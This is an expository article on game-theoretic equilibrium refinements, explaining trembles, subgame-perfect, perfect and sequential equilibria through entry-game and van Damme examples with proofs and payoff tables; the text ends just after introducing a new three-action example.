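# Trembles in extensive-form games and how they select sequential equilibria

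## Why does Nash equilibrium say so little about moves that are never reached?

An equilibrium refinement is an extra condition that rules out some of a game's Nash equilibria because they rest on behaviour no sensible player would carry out. Some refinements use trembles, which are small probabilities that a player takes an action regardless of what they intend. The analyst adds trembles to a game, finds the equilibria of the altered game and follows them as the trembles shrink to zero. Reinhard Selten proposed this method in 1975. In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced a close relative, sequential equilibrium, which attaches explicit beliefs to the players' strategies. Both address a gap in Nash equilibrium, which tightly constrains what players do along the path that play takes but hardly constrains what they would do elsewhere.

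The gap matters in games where players move one after another. Game theorists draw such a game as a tree, called its extensive form. Play starts at the root, each decision point belongs to one player, each branch is an action available there, and each end point lists every player's payoff. In the usual small example, an entrant firm chooses Out or Enter. If it chooses Out, the game ends. The entrant gets 0, and the incumbent firm keeps the market and gets 2. If it chooses Enter, the incumbent chooses between Accommodate, which gives each firm 1, and Fight, a price war that gives each firm −1.

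The entry game can be extended to include chance and hidden moves. If demand might turn out high or low before the entrant decides, the analyst assigns that move to nature, a fictitious player with fixed probabilities and no payoffs. For a hidden move, suppose the entrant could arrive with a large plant or a small one, and the incumbent saw only that someone had entered. The incumbent's two decision points would then form one information set, a group of decision points that the player who moves there cannot tell apart, and the incumbent would have to respond the same way at both. In the plain entry game, every information set has a single decision point. The standard theory also assumes perfect recall, which means that players never forget what they knew or did. An entrant who built the large plant and moves again later still knows which plant it built.

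A strategy is a complete plan, with one action for each of the player's information sets, including sets that the plan itself prevents play from reaching. Bonanno (2015), in *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)*, gives two reasons for specifying actions at these unreached sets. A cautious player might want instructions in case they slip in carrying out the earlier part of the plan. The strategy can also be read as the other players' belief about what this player would do, and the entrant needs such a belief before choosing Out.

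Players can randomise with a mixed strategy, which is a single lottery over complete plans held before play, or with a behaviour strategy, which gives a separate probability for each action at each information set. In Bonanno's example, a player picks a or b and, after b, may later have to pick e or f. The mixed strategy puts probability 1/12 on the plan (a, e), 4/12 on (a, f), 2/12 on (b, e) and 5/12 on (b, f). The plans containing b have a total probability of 7/12, and (b, e) accounts for 2/12 of that. A behaviour strategy that picks b with probability 7/12 and then e with probability 2/7 therefore produces the same probability at every end point. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that an equivalent behaviour strategy always exists under perfect recall. Calculating the probability of e, however, requires dividing by the probability of b. If the mixed strategy put no weight on b, the result would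 be zero over zero, and any probability for e would work equally well.

### An empty threat in equilibrium

A strategy profile (one strategy for each player) is a Nash equilibrium if no player can get a higher expected payoff by switching strategies while the others keep theirs. The payoffs in the entry game are as follows, with the entrant's first.

| | Accommodate | Fight |
|---|---|---|
| Out | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
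| Enter | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |

(Enter, Accommodate) is a Nash equilibrium because either firm would do worse by switching alone. (Out, Fight) is also a Nash equilibrium. The entrant gets 0 and would get −1 by entering. The incumbent gets 2 and would still get 2 after switching to Accommodate, because its plan has no effect when the entrant stays out. But if the entrant did enter, the incumbent would earn −1 by fighting and 1 by accommodating, so an incumbent that cares only about these payoffs would not fight.

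A little algebra shows where the definition loses its grip. Let p be the probability that the entrant enters and q the probability that the incumbent fights if that happens. The incumbent's expected payoff is

2(1 − p) + p(1 − 2q).

The incumbent's expected payoff changes with q at the rate −2p. When p is positive, the incumbent wants q as low as possible, but when p is zero, q has no effect on its payoff. Nash equilibrium depends only on the expected payoff of the whole game, as *Symbolic Computation of Sequential Equilibria* (2024) points out, and that payoff stays the same when plans in unreached parts of the tree change. The only restriction on q then comes from the entrant, which expects 1 − 2q from entering and is willing to stay out when q is at least 1/2. So every profile with Out and a fighting probability from 1/2 to 1 is a Nash equilibrium.

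Unreached moves determine the outcome here. The entrant stays out, and the incumbent gets 2 instead of 1, because the entrant expects a price war that the incumbent would not start even if the entrant came in.

After Out, the incumbent's two plans lead to the same end point, so they tie whatever the payoff there. In the survey chapter *Strategic Equilibrium*, van Damme (2002) observes that in a game of the same shape, both equilibrium outcomes remain for every nearby choice of payoffs. We therefore cannot rule out the bad equilibrium by arguing that exact ties are rare.

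Defending (Out, Fight) on the grounds that the incumbent has announced a policy and will stick to it changes the game. If the incumbent could bind itself before the entrant moved, for example by signing a contract, the tree should start with the decision to sign, and a promise to fight would keep the entrant out and earn the incumbent 2. The tree as drawn has no such move. Economists overlooked this point for some time. *A Nobel Prize for Game Theorists* (Gul, 1997) recounts that in the theory of entry deterrence before 1965, incumbents held prices low to keep competitors away, but the theory did not explain why a competitor should expect prices to stay low after it had entered.

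### Subgame perfection, and where it stops

Selten first addressed this problem in 1965 by applying the equilibrium test to parts of the tree as well as to the whole. A subgame is a part that could stand as a game of its own. It starts at a decision point that is alone in its information set, contains everything that follows, and does not split any information set, so a player moving inside it always knows that play is inside it. A strategy profile is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if it gives a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches.

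In the entry game, the incumbent's decision point begins a subgame with one player and two actions, and its only equilibrium is Accommodate. Subgame perfection therefore rules out (Out, Fight) and all the equilibria in which the incumbent fights with high probability but not certainty, leaving (Enter, Accommodate). When every information set in a tree has one point, an analyst can find the subgame-perfect equilibria by backward induction, which means working backwards from the ends of the tree. Van Damme notes that such trees have exactly one subgame-perfect equilibrium when payoffs are generic, meaning that they avoid rare coincidences such as exact ties. Every finite game has at least one subgame-perfect equilibrium.

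But the repair depends on finding a subgame to test, and a small change in how the game tree is drawn can remove it. Van Damme shows this with a game in which player 1 can choose Take, which gives both players 2, or go on. If player 1 goes on, both players learn this and then choose simultaneously, player 1 between Top and Bottom and player 2 between Left and Right. The payoffs are as follows, with player 1's listed first and x left unspecified.

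| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Take | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Go on, then Top | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Go on, then Bottom | 0, 1 | 0, x |

The last two rows form a subgame. Top gives player 1 more than Bottom against either reply, for any x, and player 2 prefers Left against Top. So the subgame has one equilibrium, (Top, Left), which gives player 1 a payoff of 3, and player 1 should go on. Player 2 would prefer the payoff of 2 from Take, and might like to threaten Right, which would leave player 1 with at most 1. Subgame perfection excludes this threat, as it did in the entry game.

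Now suppose player 1 makes a single choice among the three rows, and player 2 picks a column without hearing whether player 1 took the sure payoff. The table is the same, but this version has no subgame apart from the whole game, so every Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect and subgame perfection no longer rules out the threat. The pair (Take, Right) is a Nash equilibrium because player 1 gets 2 and could get at most 1 by switching, while player 2 gets 2 with either column.

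A careful player 2 ought to choose the same way in the sequential and simultaneous versions, even though only in the sequential one does player 2 know that player 1 has turned down a sure 2. Player 2's choice affects payoffs only if player 1 has not taken the 2, so player 2 should choose as if that had happened in both versions. Van Damme likewise argues that the changes look inessential, and that an agreement players would keep in one version ought to be one they would keep in the other. That seems right, and it means subgame perfection depends on a feature of how the game is drawn that should not matter.

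### Zero divided by zero

The obvious next step is to require optimal behaviour at every information set, whether or not a subgame begins there. This is easy to state when the set has a single decision point, but in a larger set the player must compare actions without knowing which point has been reached.

In a third way of drawing van Damme's game, player 1 chooses among Take, Top and Bottom at the root, and player 2 learns only whether player 1 chose Take. If not, player 2 moves at an information set with two points, one after Top and one after Bottom. No subgame starts there, because neither point is alone in its set, so (Take, Right) is again subgame perfect. If x = 0, player 2 gets 1 from Left and 0 from Right at both points. Right is then a mistake even though player 2 doesn't know which point has been reached, but subgame perfection still allows it. Bonanno has a three-player example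 of the same failure, in which the third player plans an action that is "strictly dominated as a choice but not as a strategy". The action gives a lower payoff at each point of the information set, but including it in a plan for the whole game doesn't reduce the third player's payoff, since the others' strategies keep play away from the set.

One could fix that problem by banning actions that are worse at every node of an information set, but this rule doesn't help when the better action differs from node to node. If x = 3 instead, player 2 still prefers Left after Top (1 against 0) but prefers Right after Bottom (3 against 1). Player 2's choice then depends on μ, the probability that player 2 assigns to Top on learning that player 1 did not take the sure payoff. Left has an expected payoff of 1 and Right has an expected payoff of 3(1 − μ), so Right is better when μ is below 2/3.

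Ordinarily a player would get μ from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

μ = P(Top) / (P(Top) + P(Bottom)),

where the probabilities on the right come from player 1's strategy. If player 1 plays Top with probability 0.3 and Bottom with probability 0.1, then μ is 3/4. But in the equilibrium under test player 1 plays Take for certain. Both probabilities are zero, the formula gives zero divided by zero, and no value of μ follows from it. The information set is off-path, meaning that play reaches it with probability zero when everyone follows the equilibrium, and off-path sets are the ones where Nash equilibrium was silent to begin with. So the natural stronger condition runs out of information at the places that need it.

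Bayes' rule cannot determine μ here, because player 2 has just seen player 1 do something that the equilibrium gives probability zero. Player 2's belief must therefore depend on some explanation of why player 1 went on. Bottom gives player 1 nothing under either reply, so player 2 may infer that player 1 meant to play Top. But if player 2 thinks player 1 went on by mistake, Bottom may seem about as likely as Top, and then Right is the better choice.

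Selten came to see his 1965 definition of "perfect" equilibrium as inadequate. He reexamined it in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games* (Selten 1975), which first circulated as a Bielefeld working paper in 1974. In the abstract, he describes his earlier use of "perfect" as "premature" and renames the old concept "subgame perfect", the name still used today.

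Selten's new proposal was to eliminate off-path information sets by assuming that players occasionally make mistakes, so every action at every information set has some small positive probability. Play then reaches every part of the tree with positive probability, and a plan for any part of it affects the expected payoff. In the entry game, suppose the entrant intends to play Out but enters by mistake with probability ε. The incumbent now expects 2 − 3ε from planning to fight and 2 − ε from planning to accommodate. Accommodating is strictly better for every positive ε, however small, which removes the tie that sustained the threat to fight.

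Bayes' rule also applies once player 1 can tremble, because unintended moves then have positive probability. If player 1 intends Take but slips to Top with probability 0.003 and to Bottom with probability 0.001, then μ, the probability of Top given a slip, is 0.003/0.004 = 3/4. It stays 3/4 if both slips become a thousand or a million times rarer.

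## How does nature force a player to deviate, and how close is the perturbed game to the original?

A formal definition of a tremble must specify when nature intervenes and what the affected player can then do. Nature can intervene separately at every information set or once before play begins. The player may then have to follow a fixed rule or may still have some choice.

### Floors and momentary insanity

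The simplest construction keeps the tree and the payoffs but restricts the players' strategies. Each action a has a minimum probability η(a) > 0, and the player who chooses there may use only behaviour strategies that play a with at least that probability. *Local Distributed Algorithms for Selfish Agents* (2016), which restates Selten's construction in modern notation, requires the minimums at each information set to add up to less than 1, so that the player keeps some choice. With three actions and minimums of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, a player who favours the first action can play it with probability at most 0.95. Chance moves need no minimums, because nature already plays each of its actions with positive probability.

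In an equilibrium of this game, players keep every inferior action at its floor and divide the remaining probability among their best actions. The floors can rule out an equilibrium even when everyone moves at once. In an example from the same paper, two players each choose red, green or blue. Both get 1 if one chooses green and the other blue, and otherwise both get 0. Red and red is a Nash equilibrium, since neither player can gain by switching alone. If every colour has a floor of ε, red still gives 0, but green gives an expected payoff of at least ε, because the other player chooses blue with at least that probability. Both players therefore keep red at its floor, which rules out the equilibrium at red and red.

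Selten's own account of where the floors come from, as van Damme sets it out, has nature hold a lottery at each information set h. With probability ε_h the player suffers "momentary insanity", and a fixed distribution σ_h, which gives every action positive probability, chooses instead. If s(a) is the probability with which the player intends to play a, the probability of actually playing it is

b(a) = (1 − ε_h)s(a) + ε_hσ_h(a).

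The lotteries at different information sets are independent, and neither ε_h nor σ_h depends on what the player intended.

The lotteries and the floors describe the same perturbed game. Given a lottery, set η(a) = ε_hσ_h(a). These floors are positive and add up to ε_h, which is less than 1. Whatever the player intends, b(a) is at least η(a), so actual play always respects the floors. For the other direction, take any b that respects the floors and solve for the intention:

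s(a) = (b(a) − η(a)) / (1 − ε_h).

These numbers are nonnegative and add up to (1 − ε_h)/(1 − ε_h) = 1, so s is a valid strategy. Each intention therefore matches exactly one permitted strategy. Payoffs depend only on what players actually do, so a profile of intentions is an equilibrium of the game with lotteries exactly when the resulting behaviour is an equilibrium of the game with floors.

An analyst can recover the lottery from the floors by setting ε_h to the sum of the floors at h and σ_h(a) to η(a)/ε_h. For example, floors of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 correspond to a slip with probability 0.06 that lands on the three actions with probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Kroer, Farina and Sandholm (2017), in *Smoothing Method for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium*, use the same algebra for the case where all n actions have an equal floor ξ. Their map (1 − nξ)q + ξ turns any unrestricted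 strategy q into a permitted one, which lets them adapt an algorithm for ordinary games to perturbed ones.

The equivalence relies on slips being independent of what the player intends. If players tended to hit the button next to the one they meant to press, the chance of each mistake would depend on the intended action, and in general no fixed set of minimum probabilities would describe the result.

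### A lottery before play

Nature can instead hold one lottery for each player before the first move. With probability 1 − ε_i, player i is free to use any strategy. With probability ε_i, nature confines player i to a deviant set D_i. The other players don't learn the result. If x_i is the strategy of the free player and d_i the strategy of the confined one, the others face the mixture

(1 − ε_i)x_i + ε_id_i.

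In the simplest case, D_i has a single member, and the confined player carries it out. Dilmé (2025), in *Sequential Equilibria in Mixed Strategies*, perturbs games in this way. Nature decides at the start whether each player is rational or a "behavioral" type who follows a prespecified, fully mixed strategy. Nature could also choose among many such types, one for each complete plan. Either way, the tremble puts floors on complete plans instead of single actions, and the proof above still holds with plans in place of actions. A plan that the deviant strategy plays with probability d_i(t) has the floor ε_id_i(t).

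The timing of the lottery makes no difference if each player moves at only one information set, because a plan is then just an action, but it matters when someone moves twice. Suppose a player faces two decisions in a row, each with a right and a wrong action, and intends the right one both times. Each decision has its own lottery, with a 0.01 chance of a slip, and a slip selects either action with equal probability. The first move is then wrong with probability 0.005, and so is the second, even after a wrong first move.

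Nature could instead hold a single lottery that, with probability 0.01, confines the player to one of the four complete plans, each equally likely. The first move is again wrong with probability 0.005. But only a confined player makes that mistake, so after it the second move is wrong with probability 1/2. An opponent who has seen the first mistake should expect quite different behaviour in the two games, which is why different equilibria can survive in them.

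A confined player may also keep some choice, in which case player i learns of the confinement and picks the member of D_i with the highest expected payoff. Myerson and Weibull (2012) study a model of this kind in *Tenable strategy blocks and settled equilibria*. Nature draws a "consideration set" of plans for each player, who alone learns the draw and optimises within it. Because they study social conventions, the likely draw is a block of conventional strategies, and the unlikely draws may be larger. To model trembles instead, an analyst makes the full strategy set the likely draw and smaller sets the rare ones.

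When confined players optimise, the strategy d_i depends on what the others do. It must therefore be determined as part of the equilibrium, so the analyst cannot specify the floors in advance.

### How many deviant sets does a player need?

One deviant set is enough if its only member is a fully mixed strategy. But if the confined player chooses optimally from the set, a single large set may have no effect. In the entry game, suppose nature confines the entrant to {Out, Enter}. This set contains all of the entrant's strategies, so an entrant who expects a price war still stays out. The incumbent never has to move, and its empty threat survives. Confining the entrant to {Enter} would eliminate the threat by forcing the incumbent to respond to entry.

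A less obvious failure occurs in van Damme's game, where player 1 can take a sure 2 or else choose Top or Bottom. If nature sometimes confines player 1 to {Top, Bottom}, player 2's information set has positive probability. But Bottom is always worse for player 1 than Top, so the confined player never picks it, and player 2 is certain that player 1 chose Top. The analyst has to add {Bottom} as a separate deviant set to give both points in the information set positive probability.

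To give every action positive probability whatever the payoffs, a collection of deviant sets must contain, for each action a at each of player i's information sets h, a set whose members all take player i's earlier actions on the way to h and then take a. A player confined to such a set cannot avoid a, provided the other players' trembles allow play to reach h. Without such a set, every deviant set has a member that never takes a at h, so the analyst can choose payoffs that make a bad enough for every confined player to avoid it.

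A player who sees one of ten signals and then chooses between two actions has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 complete plans. Putting a minimum probability on every plan requires 1,024 single-plan deviant sets, but using one deviant set for each action after each signal requires only 20. Even two fixed plans would be enough, one that always picks the first action and one that always picks the second. With only these two plans, however, the two actions' trembles have the same ratio after every signal, which restricts the beliefs that other players can form.

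### How far do expected payoffs move?

All of these constructions stay close to the original game in a sense that takes only a few lines to prove. Let every payoff lie between −M and M, and let E be the sum of the probabilities of all the lotteries. Fix what the free players intend. Let u be a player's expected payoff in the original game, and let q be the probability that at least one lottery goes against someone. If none does, play follows the same probabilities as in the original game. If at least one does, the player's expected payoff is some number B between −M and M. The expected payoff in the perturbed game is therefore

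(1 − q)u + qB,

which differs from u by q(B − u). Since B and u are at most 2M apart and q is at most E, the difference is at most 2M × E. The argument works whether the confined player follows a fixed rule or optimises.

The bound also limits how much a player could gain in the original game by switching from their intended strategy in a perturbed equilibrium. The payoff from the intended strategy differs between the two games by at most 2ME, and so does the payoff from any alternative, so no switch can gain more than 4ME. As E goes to zero, that gain vanishes, and any limit of the intended strategies is a Nash equilibrium of the original game. *Local Distributed Algorithms for Selfish Agents* proves a similar result for games that may go on forever, by assuming that expected payoffs vary continuously with strategies.

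E depends on the length of the game as well as the size of each tremble. If play passes through 100 information sets and each has a 0.01 chance of a slip, E is 1 and the bound is useless. A slip really is likely in such a game, since the chance of getting through without one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With a 0.0001 chance at each set, E falls to 0.01. A lottery before play adds only one term per player to E, however long the game is.

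The strategy sets converge too. At any information set, intended and actual probabilities differ by ε_h|σ_h(a) − s(a)|, which is at most ε_h. So every strategy in the original game has a permitted strategy within ε_h of it, and every permitted strategy is also a strategy in the original game. The restricted sets therefore approach the full set in Hausdorff distance, the greatest distance from a point in either set to the nearest point in the other. Dilmé (2024) uses the same measure in *Sequentially Stable Outcomes* to describe how perturbed games approach the original.

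### The entry game with a one per cent tremble

Suppose each firm slips with probability 0.01, and a slip is equally likely to produce either of its two actions. Every action is then played with probability at least 0.005. Let p again be the probability of entry and q the probability that the incumbent fights. Since p can no longer be zero, the incumbent keeps q at its minimum of 0.005. Entering then gives the entrant 1 − 2q = 0.99, compared with 0 from staying out, so the entrant raises p to its maximum of 0.995. In this equilibrium, which is the only one, the entrant intends to enter and the incumbent intends to accommodate.

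The entrant's expected payoff is 0.995 × 0.99 = 0.98505, and the incumbent's is 0.01 more, or 0.99505. Without trembles, both would get 1. The general bound, with M = 2 and E = 0.02, allows a difference of 0.08, so it is loose here.

Suppose the entrant intends to stay out and the incumbent intends to carry out its threat to fight. By planning to accommodate instead, the incumbent gains 0.0099 measured before play, but 1.98 measured after the entrant has come in. The following table repeats the calculation for larger and smaller trembles.

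| Chance of a slip at each decision | Entrant's equilibrium payoff | Incumbent's equilibrium payoff | Gain from dropping the threat, before play | Same gain, after entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.855 | 0.955 | 0.09 | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.98505 | 0.99505 | 0.0099 | 1.98 |
| 0.001 | 0.9985 | 0.9995 | 0.000999 | 1.998 |

The gain from dropping the threat, measured before play, shrinks with the tremble but stays positive, so a player who optimises exactly will still drop it. If players could ignore gains of up to 0.01 before play, the threat could again be part of an equilibrium at the one per cent tremble, but the same tolerance applied after entry would still rule it out.

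The lottery before play gives the same answer more simply. If nature restricts the entrant to {Enter} with probability 0.01 and never restricts the incumbent, the incumbent accommodates with certainty, an unrestricted entrant chooses to enter, and both firms get exactly 1.

### Why payoffs after a surprise need not converge

Games with close expected payoffs before play can have different expected payoffs after an unexpected move. In the version of van Damme's game where player 2 learns only that player 1 did not take the sure 2, suppose x = 3 and player 1 slips to Top with probability 0.003 and to Bottom with probability 0.001, as before. When player 2 has to move, Left gives an expected payoff of 1 and Right gives 0.75. Swapping the two slip probabilities raises the expected payoff from Right to 2.25.

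Before play begins, the trembles barely change player 2's expected payoff. A player 2 who plans to play Right expects 1.995 in the first case and 2.001 in the second, compared with exactly 2 without trembles. Making all the slips proportionally rarer moves both figures closer to 2, but player 2's expected payoff from Right once player 1 has gone on stays at 0.75 in the first case and 2.25 in the second. If the ratio of the slips keeps alternating between 3:1 and 1:3 as they shrink, this conditional payoff also keeps alternating and never converges.

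The payoff bound does not guarantee that conditional payoffs are close off the path. The conditional payoff at an information set is the set's contribution to the expected payoff divided by the probability of reaching it. Off the path, that probability is about as small as the trembles, so dividing by it can turn an error of at most 2ME into one of order M. On the path, the probability stays above some positive number, so conditional payoffs converge.

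The probabilities of different slips can also shrink at different speeds. Dilmé's 2024 paper uses the beer–quiche game, in which player 1 is either strong or weak and chooses a breakfast, and player 2 sees the breakfast but not the type and decides whether to fight. Both types intend to have quiche. In the nth perturbed game, the strong type has beer by mistake with probability 1/(n + 1)² and the weak type with probability 1/(n + 1). If player 1 is strong with probability 90%, player 2 initially puts the chance of a weak opponent at 10%. At n = 99, seeing beer raises it to about 92%, and it approaches certainty as n grows. Both slip probabilities go to zero, but their ratio determines what player 2 believes after seeing beer.

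Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, any sequence of perturbed games has a subsequence along which the beliefs at every information set converge. Different subsequences may converge to different beliefs, though, and the original game provides no basis for choosing among them.

### Existence, and Selten's definition of perfect equilibrium

This approach is useful only if every perturbed game has an equilibrium, which Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees. The theorem concerns a rule that assigns to each point in a nonempty, closed, bounded and convex set a nonempty convex subset of that set. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members. If the rule has no sudden jumps (technically, if it has a closed graph), then some point belongs to the subset assigned to it.

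In a game, the points are strategy profiles, and the rule assigns to each profile all the best replies to it. A profile that is among its own best replies is an equilibrium. When a player moves twice, their expected payoff depends on the product of their own probabilities, so the average of two best behaviour strategies need not be a best one. Selten avoided this problem in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* by introducing the agent normal form, which treats each information set as a separate player, called an agent, with the same payoffs as the original player who moves there. An agent chooses only once, so its expected payoff is linear in its own probabilities, and any average of best replies is again a best reply.

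The remaining conditions of Kakutani's theorem are easy to check. The strategies that respect an agent's floors form a closed, bounded and convex set, which is nonempty because the floors add up to less than 1. The agent's payoff is linear in its own strategy, so it has a maximum on this set. Expected payoffs are continuous in everyone's probabilities, so best replies remain best replies in the limit. The theorem therefore gives a profile in which every agent responds optimally to all the others.

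We still need to show that a player who controls several agents cannot gain by changing several actions at once. Suppose a player makes such changes, and consider the last information set where they do. Play reaches it with positive probability, and under perfect recall the player's own earlier choices don't affect the relative likelihood of the points in it. The original behaviour there is therefore still optimal, and the player loses nothing by going back to it. Repeating this step back to the beginning of the game restores the original strategy without any loss, so the changes cannot have produced a gain.

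When a lottery before play decides whether each player is free or confined to a deviant set, the analyst treats the free and confined versions of each player as separate players. If the deviant set is a list of plans, the confined player must be able to randomise among them. The enlarged game is then an ordinary finite game, and Myerson and Weibull get an equilibrium directly from Nash's theorem.

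Selten calls a profile of behaviour strategies a perfect equilibrium if, for some sequence of minimum probabilities going to zero, the perturbed games have equilibria that converge to it. The profile need not be a limit along every such sequence. Placing the minimum probabilities on complete plans instead of individual moves gives normal-form perfect equilibrium.

Every finite game with perfect recall has a perfect equilibrium. For any sequence of floors that shrinks to zero, each perturbed game has an equilibrium. The sequence of these equilibria may not converge, but the set of strategy profiles is compact (closed and bounded), so some subsequence does, and its limit is a perfect equilibrium. Perfect equilibria are also subgame perfect. Play reaches every subgame with positive probability in the perturbed games, so each equilibrium of a perturbed game is also an equilibrium in every perturbed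 subgame. Applying the payoff bound inside each subgame then shows that the limit is a Nash equilibrium there.

Van Damme gives an equivalent test that doesn't require solving any perturbed game. A profile s is perfect if and only if some sequence of fully mixed profiles converges to s and, at every information set, what s prescribes is a best reply to each profile in the sequence. Suppose first that equilibria of perturbed games converge to s. In these equilibria, players give an action more than its floor probability only if it is a best reply. Since the floors shrink to zero, every action that s uses is eventually above its floor, so it is a best reply. Conversely, suppose we have the fully mixed sequence. For each profile in it, build a perturbed game in which the floor for each action that s doesn't use is that action's probability in the profile, and the floors for the actions that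 s does use are much smaller. Late enough in the sequence, only actions that s uses are above their floors, and those are best replies, so each profile is an equilibrium of its perturbed game.

*A Characterization of Sequential Equilibrium through ε-Perfect γ-Sequential Equilibrium* (2025) notes that Kreps and Wilson had to rely on Selten's existence result for his own equilibrium concept to prove that sequential equilibria exist.

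## When is a limit of perturbed equilibria a sequential equilibrium?

Selten's definition of perfect equilibrium includes only the limit of the perturbed strategies, not the beliefs that Bayes' rule derives from them. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, made beliefs part of the equilibrium. They required every decision to be part of an optimal strategy for the rest of the game, which a player can judge only with some belief about how play reached that decision.

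### Strategies with beliefs attached

An assessment is a pair (b, μ). The first part, b, is a profile of behaviour strategies. The second, μ, is a belief system, which assigns a probability μ(x) to each decision point x, so that the probabilities within each information set add up to 1. Together they determine what player i can expect on having to move at an information set h:

U_i(b, μ | h) = Σ μ(x) × V_i(b | x), summing over the points x in h.

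Here V_i(b | x) is player i's expected payoff if play starts at x and everyone follows b.

The assessment is sequentially rational if no player, at any of their information sets, can raise this number by changing their own strategy from there on:

U_i(b, μ | h) ≥ U_i(b_i′, b_−i, μ | h) for every strategy b_i′,

where b_−i stands for the other players' strategies, which stay fixed along with the beliefs.

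The assessment is consistent if some sequence of fully mixed profiles b¹, b², … converges to b and produces the beliefs in the limit:

μ(x) = lim P_n(x) / P_n(h).

When everyone follows bⁿ, play reaches x with probability P_n(x) and h with probability P_n(h). A sequential equilibrium is an assessment that is consistent and sequentially rational. On the path of play, consistency means that beliefs follow Bayes' rule. Off the path, where Bayes' rule gives zero over zero, beliefs are the limits of the ratios P_n(x)/P_n(h). The profiles bⁿ don't have to be equilibria of any game.

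Consistency restricts beliefs more than one might expect. Suppose players 1 and 2 each choose Stay or Move without seeing the other's choice. If both stay, the game ends. Otherwise player 3 learns that somebody moved, but not who, and responds. Take a profile in which both players stay, and let them move by mistake, independently, with small probabilities p and q. Player 1 moves alone with probability p(1 − q), and both move with probability pq. Both moving is therefore q/(1 − q) times as likely as player 1 moving alone, and this ratio goes to zero as q does. So in every consistent assessment with this profile, player 3 is certain that exactly one player moved, but can assign any probabilities to which player it was.

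Kreps and Wilson explained their definition by saying that a surprised player adopts an alternative hypothesis about the strategies in use and applies Bayes' rule to it. They called the resulting beliefs structurally consistent, and claimed that all consistent beliefs are structurally consistent. Kreps and Ramey (1987), in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*, showed that this claim is false. In the three-player game, for example, if the two slips are equally likely, player 3's limiting beliefs are 1/2 that only player 1 moved, 1/2 that only player 2 did, and 0 that both did. No single hypothesis gives these probabilities, because if players 1 and 2 might each have moved alone, then p and q both lie strictly between 0 and 1, and the chance that both moved is positive.

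Van Damme faults the original motivation for consistency, not the definition itself. A player who has really switched to a new hypothesis about the opponents should respond to that hypothesis, but sequential rationality has the player keep responding to the original strategies. The objection seems fair, though it means consistency needs another motivation, and Van Damme points to a later justification by Elon Kohlberg and Philip Reny. *A Characterization of Sequential Equilibrium through ε-Perfect γ-Sequential Equilibrium* recounts that Kreps and Wilson were themselves dissatisfied with the condition. A practical complaint is that the definition gives no guidance on finding a suitable sequence.

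### Why a perfect equilibrium is sequential

Perturbed games provide such a sequence. Kreps and Wilson proved that if b is a perfect equilibrium of a finite game with perfect recall, then some beliefs μ make (b, μ) a sequential equilibrium.

Since b is perfect, it is the limit of equilibria bⁿ of perturbed games whose floors shrink to zero. Every action has positive probability under bⁿ, so play reaches every information set with positive probability, and Bayes' rule gives the belief μⁿ(x) = P_n(x)/P_n(h) at each node x in an information set h.

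These beliefs may not converge, but, as before, some subsequence of them converges at every information set. We call the limit μ. The strategies still converge to b along this subsequence. The assessment (b, μ) is consistent because the bⁿ are fully mixed and μ is the limit of the beliefs they produce.

Sequential rationality takes two steps. Begin inside a perturbed game, and suppose that player i, at some information set h, could gain an amount g by switching to another permitted strategy from h onwards. Player i could have planned this switch before play began. It makes no difference unless play reaches h, and it doesn't affect the chance of reaching any point in h, so it would raise player i's payoff before play by exactly P_n(h) × g. Since P_n(h) is positive, bⁿ would not be an equilibrium. Hence, for every permitted b_i′,

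U_i(bⁿ, μⁿ | h) ≥ U_i(b_i′, bⁿ_−i, μⁿ | h).

We now take the limit as n grows. A strategy b_i′ of the original game may give some action zero probability, which is below the floor, so we apply the inequality to the closest permitted strategy, which converges to b_i′ as the floors vanish. Both sides of the inequality are sums of products of action probabilities, beliefs and payoffs, so they vary continuously with the strategies and beliefs, and the inequality holds in the limit. Therefore (b, μ) is sequentially rational, which completes the proof.

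The last step works because a conditional payoff is continuous in strategies and beliefs together. If it is treated as a function of strategies alone, it can jump when the probability of reaching the information set goes to zero. Different subsequences may lead to different beliefs, in which case the same perfect equilibrium is part of more than one sequential equilibrium.

### Checking one decision at a time

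Checking sequential rationality directly means considering every way a player could change their plan from h onwards. The one-deviation principle simplifies this: in a consistent assessment, if no player can gain by changing what they do at a single information set, then no player can gain by changing what they do at several. Hendon, Jacobsen and Sloth show in *The One-Deviation Principle for Sequential Rationality* that the principle also holds under a weaker condition than consistency.

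Some condition on beliefs is necessary, though. Suppose player 1 chooses Out, L or R, and player 2 learns only that player 1 did not choose Out. Player 2 can stop and get 1, or continue and guess between L and R, getting 2 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose also that player 2 is certain of L when deciding whether to continue but certain of R when guessing, despite learning nothing in between. Guessing R is then optimal at the second decision. Given that plan, player 2 expects 0 from continuing under the earlier belief, so stopping is optimal at the first decision. Player 2 cannot gain by changing either decision alone, but under the earlier belief, continuing and guessing L would yield 2 instead of 1.

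Consistency rules out this change of mind. Under any fully mixed profile, the probability of reaching each point of the guessing stage is the probability of reaching the corresponding earlier point times the probability that player 2 continues. The probability of continuing is the same at both points, so it cancels in Bayes' rule. The same cancellation happens in every game with perfect recall, so a player's own past choices don't affect the relative likelihood of the points in one of their information sets. The proof above also used perfect recall to ensure that a switch from h onwards doesn't affect play that bypasses h.

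### A game that seems to have no solution

In the next game, player 1 picks A, B or C. If player 1 picks A, the game ends. Otherwise, player 2 picks X or Y, knowing that player 1 picked B or C but not which. Player 1's payoff is listed first.

| | Player 1 picks A | Player 1 picks B | Player 1 picks C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 2 plans X | 3, 0 | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Player 2 plans Y | 3, 0 | 2, 2 | 6, 0 |

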